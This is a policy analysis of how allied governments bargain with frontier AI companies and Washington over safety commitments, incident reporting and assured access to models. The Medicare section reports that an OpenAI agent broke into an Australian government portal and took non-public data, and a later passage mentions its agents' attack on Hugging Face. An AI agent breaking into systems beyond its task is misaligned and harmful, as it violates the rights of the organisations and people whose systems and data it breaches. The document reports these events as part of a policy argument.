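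The Seoul text required each company to publish a framework for measuring and limiting severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of that February, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Mistral missed the deadline.

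The other Seoul promises were harder to check, as a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 but did not publish detailed information on its safety tests for more than a month, according to TIME. Google had called the first version experimental. When Fortune asked whether AISI had evaluated the model, a Google spokesperson did not answer. Google reportedly confirmed later that AISI had received the model only after its release.

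*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis in August. PauseAI (2025), which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, published the letter, in which the signatories accused Google of failing to honour paragraph VIII of the commitments, on public transparency. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks.

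Both positions are defensible because paragraph VIII is loosely worded. In it, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their safety commitments, but it sets no deadline and exempts sensitive commercial information. It says companies should share the confidential details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate. Google's home government is the United States, so Britain, which had hosted the summit, had no clear right to those details. Even so, a safety report published a month after a model's public release comes too late to warn the people who have already used it.

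Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3, giving AISI early access in late 2025. It signed its memorandum with Britain that December. The letter may have contributed, though Google also had a commercial interest in good relations with the British government.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can also withdraw a promise before anyone has the chance to test it. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would stop training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

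Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. In 2023 it had hoped that governments and other companies would adopt similar rules, but governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without a fixed threshold the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The new policy also no longer requires a pause when competitors are close behind, which is when a pledge to pause matters most because the company is most tempted to continue.

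No allied government had a right to be consulted, although Britain had signed a memorandum with Anthropic a year earlier and Australia was about to sign a statement of intent. An official who relies on a company's safety policy should therefore keep a dated copy and compare each new version with it. The new risk reports should make Anthropic's conduct easier to follow than the old pledge to pause did, since outsiders could not have known how close the company was to pausing.

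### Promised investment

A data centre is easier to check than a safety policy. In September 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a project with Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale. OpenAI would explore using up to 8,000 advanced chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 in later years. In April 2026 it put the project on hold, blaming energy costs and regulation, and said it would continue when conditions were right.

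Britain had no claim against OpenAI, which had said only that it would explore using the chips. Both sides had already got what they wanted from the project in September, when ministers could announce the investment and OpenAI could appear alongside them.

OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi depends much less on whether OpenAI finds the local costs attractive, because G42 pays for most of it. Announced totals are a poor guide to how serious a promised investment is. A government should instead look for signs that the company has spent money it cannot recover, such as a signed grid connection agreement or an order for chips.

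### Australia and the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. This one was an internal version without the usual safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

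The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the following weeks. The last date in the table comes from Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
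| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

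OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government added nine days. The company had emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency at first rated the incident as low in impact. OpenAI had more senior contacts in the government, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is not clear whether Altman knew of the breach by then.

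No law specifically required OpenAI to report what its agent had done. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. An incident clause in a contract would probably not have helped either, because the agent was not working for Services Australia.

Whether OpenAI broke the criminal law is less certain. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges for that reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

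At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began by apologising. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI should have told the agency much sooner but had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thought it better to inform people "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email.

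OpenAI says it has since changed its practice. It has promised to notify victims of breaches immediately and is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, which involves searching about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents and had identified at least five Australian government websites from which its agents had taken data. These are OpenAI's own figures, but the organisations it notified can confirm that it did so.

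The Australian government has so far only announced plans. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, without publishing the findings behind them. It intends to create an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and to introduce a bill in 2027. One recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another is to consider a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. A developer whose agent broke into another portal that week could still have chosen whether to tell anyone.

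### Canada and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canada's dispute with OpenAI began after 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, most of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" but had not told the police. After the ban, she opened a second account.

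No Canadian statute specifically required an AI company to report such a user, so OpenAI applied its own test of whether a conversation showed an imminent and credible risk. Lawsuits by British Columbia and victims' families may establish whether more general law imposed a duty to warn.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa on 24 February. He said ministers were disappointed that the company had offered no "concrete changes". The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation. Two days later, OpenAI conceded in a letter that under its new rules it would have referred the account to the police. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

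Solomon then spoke to Altman by video on 4 March and announced further commitments. The minister said Altman had agreed to review old cases under the new rules and report any that OpenAI had missed. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that a company spokesperson confirmed other parts of the conversation but did not specifically confirm this commitment. According to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026), OpenAI would also report to the minister on its new systems for identifying dangerous users, and Solomon would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model.

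An oral agreement that only one side describes in full is very hard to monitor. Solomon could have asked Altman to sign a list of commitments with dates. To show progress on the review of old cases, OpenAI would only need to report how many accounts it had re-examined and how many it had referred to the police.

OpenAI has been much less willing to hand over evidence about the shooting. On the day in September when British Columbia sued the company in California, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). No court has ruled on that allegation.

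The province's privacy commissioner had also asked for information about OpenAI's policies and the shooter's use of ChatGPT. When the company did not comply, the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the documents. OpenAI has asked a court in British Columbia to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

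In November OpenAI asked the judge hearing the lawsuits to dismiss them and keep the chat records sealed, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same protection under the First Amendment to the US Constitution as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia went to court in California because OpenAI has its headquarters there, and it now faces a defence based on American constitutional law. The province's own politics may also affect the case, since Sharma's party had just lost power and she urged the incoming government to continue it (CityNews, 2026, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*).

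OpenAI probably behaved differently in the two countries for legal reasons. In Australia, it was not expected to face penalties, so an apology carried little legal risk. In Canada, anything it discloses about the shooting could help the people suing it, but it can accept new rules for future cases without admitting fault.

### Publicity, contracts, inquiries and laws

Publicity produced the fastest results. OpenAI offered Canada new procedures within two days of the meeting in Ottawa, though it had been revising its rules for some months. Journalists can also obtain what a government cannot. Mother Jones, an American magazine, published parts of the shooter's conversations in September and November while the province was still asking for them. But publicity requires somebody to know about the failure, and governments do not always want the attention. While the Medicare breach was still secret,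 the official in charge of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

The threat of lost contracts is weaker when the government needs the supplier or wants its investment. Australia hoped to attract research and development from American AI companies while it was investigating OpenAI. Marles said after the review that AI was not a technology Australians could run away from. A ministry with a tested alternative can make a more believable threat, but it can only threaten to withhold its own purchases.

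Parliamentary inquiries can question a company in public and put its answers on the record. Giving evidence to an Australian inquiry, Kwon admitted fault, explained the delay and said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting. But an inquiry has little power over a witness who lives abroad. The chair of a separate Senate inquiry had to send Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei written requests to attend. A regulator that can order a company to hand over documents has more power, but British Columbia's privacy commissioner was still waiting for OpenAI's documents at the end of October, more than four months after opening the investigation.

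Legislation takes longest, but it is the only one of these remedies that would have obliged OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic opposes a reporting law in Australia. The difficult part is deciding when the deadline starts. If a company has 72 hours from discovering an incident, it can meet the deadline and still be weeks late, as OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach in its own records. A useful law would also require companies to monitor what their agents do during training and tests. Australia expects to protect companies that report promptly from some penalties, which should make them less afraid to look for incidents.

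In late 2026, Canada joined an AI safety declaration that critics faulted for lacking enforcement, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* (2026). Such declarations still have some value because companies care about their reputation. The leading companies met the Seoul deadline without the threat of a fine, and they scored well above average on the White House commitments. OpenAI also told Australia about a breach that the government might never have found, although OpenAI began searching for such incidents only after its agents' attack on the American company Hugging Face became public.

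## Dealing with the company, with Washington, or with both

A reporting law or a public inquiry can make a company behave better, but neither limits the US government's power to stop the company from delivering. An official therefore has to decide how much to bargain with the company and how much with Washington. Experts disagree, partly because they worry about different failures.

### The case for companies

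Anton Leicht advises allies to deal mainly with companies. An agreement between governments can fail over an unrelated dispute, as the Technology Prosperity Deal did over trade. OpenAI and Anthropic will want foreign customers whoever is president, and a company with data centres abroad will lobby to protect them.

The events of June 2026 support him only in part. Anthropic did argue against the export control directive, but it reportedly settled by offering American officials earlier access to its new models, which put allied testers further behind them. A company lobbies for its own interests and may give up something an ally wanted in order to get its product back on sale.

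Hosting data centres also gives a country less influence than it may expect. Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent, according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*. Foreign companies own or control much of the rest. If they or their governments restricted access, servers in Britain could become unusable.

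### The case for governments

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey want Britain to negotiate access guarantees between governments rather than through commercial contracts, according to the university's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). Their best argument is that the US government cut off the models in June, so only the US government can promise not to do it again. Their paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer-reviewed.

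They also point out that access can end without a government order, because some AI companies depend on huge amounts of outside investment. This weakens the case for relying on governments alone. A promise from Washington not to interfere would do little to protect access if the company went bankrupt, raised its prices or preferred other customers.

Besides a guarantee, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend running advanced models on local servers and listing the loss of access in the national risk register. They also warn about the fallback, Chinese open-weight models. Washington has reportedly considered restricting their use in the United States. If it asked allies to do the same, a country's main supply and its replacement could both depend on decisions in Washington.

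Chatham House places more weight on the terms of a deal than on whom it is with. It advises a country that aligns with a superpower to write down each side's obligations, the access it will get and the conditions for suspending the arrangement. It also advises the country to keep enough technical staff to be able to evaluate foreign models and to leave the arrangement if the terms get worse. It recommends that countries with a scarce industrial asset trade it to a company for guaranteed long-term access, so it does not rule out dealing with either a government or a company.

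Formal terms help most in ordinary disputes, because in an emergency a superpower can usually interpret the conditions for suspension in its own favour. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published nine days before the June directive, warned that political alignment does not guarantee access to the most advanced models in a crisis.

### Bargaining jointly

The same article suggests that countries negotiate with AI companies as a bloc. The companies want governments' trust and want to avoid a disruption that spreads through the financial system or the internet, and a group of countries can offer more of both than one can. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* goes further and proposes that allies demand military access comparable to that of American forces, and later bind the United States so that it cannot use its dominance in AI to crush them.

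Joint bargaining can lower the price by removing some of the company's alternatives. In the earlier invented example, with sums in millions of dollars, the company could earn 100 by selling its computing capacity to another customer if the talks failed. If that customer is a second ally, the two allies agree not to buy separately, and nobody else wants the capacity, the company would earn nothing without a deal. The gain to divide rises from 200 to 300, and the first country's price falls from 500 to 450. The tactic fails if an American bank would pay as much as the second ally for the capacity, which is likely while companies are short of capacity.

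The members of a bloc also have to resist separate offers. In an opinion article, *Britain needs domestic AI power now or risks becoming a US vassal*, Holly (2026) says that Keir Starmer asked President Trump to put Britain on a list of countries with approved access, and Trump refused. Had Trump agreed, Britain would have had less reason to help France or Canada. Leicht expects that Britain, Japan and South Korea may prefer their own arrangements with Washington to a joint project.

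A bloc may also be able to use its strongest threat only once. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that companies will look for other suppliers after the first threat.

Countries already cooperate on technology without the superpowers. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* counts 186 agreements or similar arrangements between 2020 and July 2025 that involved technologically advanced middle powers and excluded the United States and China. Slightly more than half covered several sectors. The institute, an American think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, argues that such agreements give countries more bargaining power as they accumulate. However, few of them required countries to confront an American company or the US government.

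A bloc could also build its own model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of mid-sized economies could reach the frontier by pooling computers, researchers and data. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Computing capacity is the larger problem. By the paper's figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 advanced Nvidia chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The partnership would also need American chips to start.

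### Triangular diplomacy

The routes affect each other, so a country cannot choose one and ignore the rest. John Stopford and Susan Strange explained why in *Rival States, Rival Firms* (1991), a study of multinational companies in Brazil, Malaysia and Kenya. They observed that governments had come to compete for the factories and technology that create wealth, and that companies controlled much of both. They called the result triangular diplomacy, in which states bargain with states, states with firms, and firms with firms.

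Companies, Washington and allied governments were all involved in the Fable 5 shutdown. Amazon reportedly warned about Anthropic's model, and the allies appealed to the White House. An official in London who dealt only with Anthropic would have missed its relationship with Amazon, which helped to start the crisis.

A gain in one relationship can also cause a loss in another, as when a digital tax on American companies provokes Washington into threatening export restrictions. Before making a demand, an official should work out which other parties it will hurt and how they are likely to respond.

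### How Britain bought Polaris

Britain has long obtained private companies' products through the US government. In 1960 President Eisenhower agreed to let Britain buy Skybolt, an air-launched missile that the Douglas Aircraft Company was developing. The Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt in 1962 because of its cost and poor test results. Britain had planned its nuclear force around the missile, and Prime Minister Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau that December to ask for a replacement. Kennedy agreed to supply Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, "on a continuing basis".

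Britain and the United States signed the Polaris Sales Agreement on 6 April 1963. Lockheed built the missiles, but Britain bought them from the US government, which ordered them together with the US Navy's own. Britain paid the same price as the Navy plus 5 per cent towards development costs. It built the submarines and warheads itself. A joint group of officials supervised the work. In the early 1980s the governments extended the agreement to Polaris's successor, Trident, which Lockheed also made.

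Britain therefore did not have to persuade Lockheed to serve a small foreign customer, because the US government, Lockheed's main customer, had placed the order. The US government also could not easily forbid a sale that it was making itself. In return, Britain assigned its submarines to NATO, except when the British government decided that supreme national interests were at stake.

Government promises to an ally can fail. Washington cancelled Skybolt, a missile on which Britain depended, but Kennedy and Macmillan had a close enough relationship to agree within weeks on Polaris as a substitute, which partly made up for the loss. A company that discontinues a model has no similar duty to an alliance.

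### Government sales and commercial sales

A foreign government can buy American weapons in two ways. One is a foreign military sale, which begins with a request to the US government. The State Department decides whether to approve the sale, and large sales also go before Congress. The US government then sends a letter of offer. Once the buyer has signed it and paid a deposit, an American military department orders the weapons from the manufacturer and transfers them to the buyer. The buyer has no contract with the manufacturer.

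In a direct commercial sale, the buyer negotiates and signs a contract with the manufacturer. The manufacturer applies to the State Department for an export licence, and Congress again reviews large sales. The manufacturer then delivers the weapons itself. A direct sale can be faster and leaves more room to bargain over price, but the buyer bears more of the risk that the licence does not arrive.

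Washington can stop both its own sales and a company's, under different legal tests. The Arms Export Control Act lets the government cancel or suspend its own sales in "unusual and compelling circumstances" when the national interest requires it, and provides for refunds. The government can revoke a company's export licence without notice whenever it considers this advisable.

| Step | Foreign military sale | Direct commercial sale | AI contract today | AI sale through the US government |
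|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs with the buyer | US government | Manufacturer | AI company | US government |
| Who delivers | US government, from the manufacturer | Manufacturer | AI company, every day | AI company, under a US government contract |
| Who licenses | The government approves its own sale | State Department | Usually nobody, until the Commerce Department requires a licence | The government approves its own sale |
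| Who can stop delivery | US government | State Department, or the manufacturer by breaking the contract | Commerce Department or the company | US government, or the company by breaking its contract with it |
| Where the buyer can complain | Consultation with the US government | The court or tribunal in the contract | The court or tribunal in the contract | Probably only consultation |

Refunds from a government can take years. Pakistan had paid for F-16 fighters through a government-to-government sale when American law ended the deliveries in 1990 because of Pakistan's nuclear programme. The aircraft stayed in storage in Arizona, and the two governments did not settle until December 1998. The United States agreed to pay about $325 million in cash and to cover much of the rest of Pakistan's claim with goods, including wheat.

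An AI version of a government sale would have some advantages. Washington would have approved the buyer in advance, and the American agency placing the order could require the company to serve the ally on the same terms as the agency. But the ally would also be exposed to disputes between the American government and the company. When Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, an ally that had bought Claude through one of those agencies would probably have lost access too. The American agency might also learn a lot about how the ally used the model.

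A licence exemption would avoid these problems. Under the AUKUS defence partnership, approved organisations in Britain and Australia have been able to receive many American defence items without individual export licences since September 2024. Congress required both countries to have comparable export controls first, and the State Department kept a list of excluded technologies. A similar exemption for frontier models could let an ally keep its own contract with OpenAI or Anthropic while Washington approved the users in advance.

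### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine began by relying on a company. In February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by his company SpaceX, and SpaceX switched it on within hours. Ukrainian troops soon depended on it, although SpaceX had made no long-term commitment to the war effort. SpaceX donated some terminals, and allied governments, including the United States and Poland, paid for others.

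Ukraine's dependence on Starlink gave SpaceX great influence over military operations. In September 2022 the company told the Pentagon that it could not keep paying for the service indefinitely. Musk also refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to occupied Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In February 2023 SpaceX disclosed that it had limited Ukraine's ability to control drones through Starlink.

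The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had bought Starlink services for Ukraine but kept the terms secret. Two people familiar with the deal told the New York Times that it covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. If so, Musk no longer controlled coverage for those terminals. Ukraine's other terminals remained under earlier arrangements.

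But a contract between the company and the Pentagon also made Ukraine more dependent on Washington. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing it for a minerals agreement. Musk denied it. The following month the US government suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images from another company, Maxar, for several days. Ukraine received the images through an American government programme, so officials could close its accounts without an export order.

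Ukraine's experience suggests that an ally should sign its AI contract itself, even if Washington pays for the service or approves it, because otherwise the ally replaces one supplier it cannot hold to account with another.

### What Washington has offered

American officials have discussed access for allies but have promised little. At the G7 summit in June 2026, governments considered a "trusted partners" scheme that would let foreign countries or companies use restricted models for cyber defence, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if it could be shut off at any moment. Several delegations raised the idea with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but the summit ended without an agreement, Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*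 reports. Amodei and Hassabis also proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, but that produced no binding result either, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026).

The White House later ran a programme of the same name for companies that want advanced models before their public release, but it gives allied governments no guarantee. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after and the programme as confusing to outsiders.

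Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains and critical minerals, asks allies to cooperate but does not guarantee them access to models. The EU and several European governments joined in late June, while restrictions on Anthropic's models were still in force, according to an Axios report carried in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The report adds that when the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it kept the power to withdraw access again. The State Department told Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, that it saw no contradiction between Pax Silica and protecting American technology. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the department launched a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies.

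The closest thing to a formal offer is the American AI Exports Program, which the administration has renamed the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". It promotes packages that combine chips, data services, models, security and applications. In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia from 78 applications. Nineteen companies lead these consortia, including Microsoft and IBM, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and chosen packages get faster export reviews, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). From 30 November, companies could also apply for support for a single foreign deal without offering a complete package.

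The programme makes its commitments to American sellers, and even those are weak. The call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026) says that selection does not guarantee an export licence, financing or any other federal support, or oblige the government to enter into any transaction. A foreign buyer gets no assurance that a model will keep running and no compensation if Washington withdraws it.

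Some terms could still be useful to an ally. Models in a package must normally be at least 51 per cent American-owned, but the department can make an exception for a foreign company in its home market. Canada might therefore ask for a package that combines American chips with Cohere's models. Washington would keep control over the chips but have less over the models. Consortia cannot include suppliers or local partners from countries such as China, so a government considering a package should check its existing contractors.

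In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil criticise the programme from the American side, arguing that Washington should use it as a tool of economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. An ally could similarly ask what a package offers that it could not buy directly. For chips, the answer may be faster licensing, since Washington was tightening the licensing rules at the same time. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that the Commerce Department introduced a rule extending chip licensing to Singapore, Brazil and three other countries on the day it announced the consortia.

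### A three-party agreement

An ally could try to combine a company's promise to supply with Washington's promise not to interfere. Because a company cannot sign a treaty, this would take two linked documents. In the first, the US government would exempt named users in the allied country from licensing and accept limits on how it suspends the exemption. The second would be a supply contract between the ally and the company, which the government agreement would mention by name. In the 1958 agreement, the US government similarly promised to authorise a private sale of a submarine reactor.

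The table sets out possible terms under the six elements of the nuclear agreements. The time limits are illustrative.

| Element | Possible term | Who owes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | General models on the American release date; restricted models for listed agencies within 10 working days of American testing | The company supplies; Washington exempts | Washington decides how long its own testing takes, unless the text sets a limit |
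| A say over use | 72 hours of consultation before a suspension, except in an emergency | Washington | The ally has no veto, and Washington defines an emergency |
| Secrecy duties | Vetted users, secure premises and no onward transfer | The ally | The ally may have to exclude some of its own companies |
| Joint body | Officials from both governments, with company engineers attending | All three | It can advise the Commerce Department but not overrule it |
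| Something in return | Computing capacity in stages, payment on delivery and shared test results | The ally | The ally cannot take back results it has shared |
| Authority in US law | An exemption by regulation, later confirmed by Congress | Washington | Until Congress acts, a new administration can change the regulation |

These terms would have made a modest difference in June 2026. The Commerce Department would probably still have called the flaw in Fable 5 an emergency and suspended access at once. But the allied users, already vetted and listed, could have asked to return on 26 June with the American trusted partners, and the EU's cybersecurity agency might not have had to wait until September for Mythos 5. The agreement would have helped more in September, because with a limit on the length of American testing, AISI would have known when its turn would come.

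Testing may be Britain's most attractive offer to Washington. The Commerce Department's testing centre has much less money than AISI, so a joint programme could get American officials results sooner than they could alone. Britain could then withhold its help from Washington as well as from the company.

### If Washington refuses or changes its mind

One objection is that Washington does not need to sign. It rejected a request for a bilateral exemption in June, according to Clubic, and it can already restrict access without having to explain why. An administration that uses access to AI as leverage will want significant concessions in return, which might include changes to an ally's digital taxes or technology laws. The European Commission has already said its legislation is "not up for negotiation", according to a spokesperson quoted in Ya Libnan.

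An ally can use the earlier example to judge how much to concede. With a 20 per cent risk of an override, the expected gain from the $500 million contract was $160 million. If an agreement with Washington halved the risk, the expected gain would rise to $180 million, and the country and the company would each be $10 million better off. For this one contract, the country should not concede more than $10 million, in tax revenue or anything else. The limit would be much higher for a whole economy that depended on the model. The company would gain as much as the country, so it should help with the lobbying.

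Washington could also sign and later withdraw. Congress did this to Britain in 1946, and no agreement can stop a later Congress from doing it again. An ally that had trusted the exemption and closed its fallback would then be worse off than if it had never signed. But a formal withdrawal would at least have to follow a procedure, which might give the ally notice, a meeting and a refund. It had none of these in June 2026.

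Withdrawal would also have a downside for the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation, where the mere possibility of Washington denying the GPS signal led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo. Allies would find a frontier model harder to duplicate, so their threat to replace the American product is weaker in AI. That threat is stronger while Washington is trying to sell the packages of 33 consortia abroad, because prospective buyers will want to know how it treated earlier ones.

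If Washington refuses, the ally can still sign contracts with companies and prepare for a later administration. The supply contract could require the company to apply for any exemption that becomes available and to add the ally's agencies to the list. Meanwhile, the ally could vet its users and tighten its export controls, as Britain and Australia had to do before they received the AUKUS exemption.
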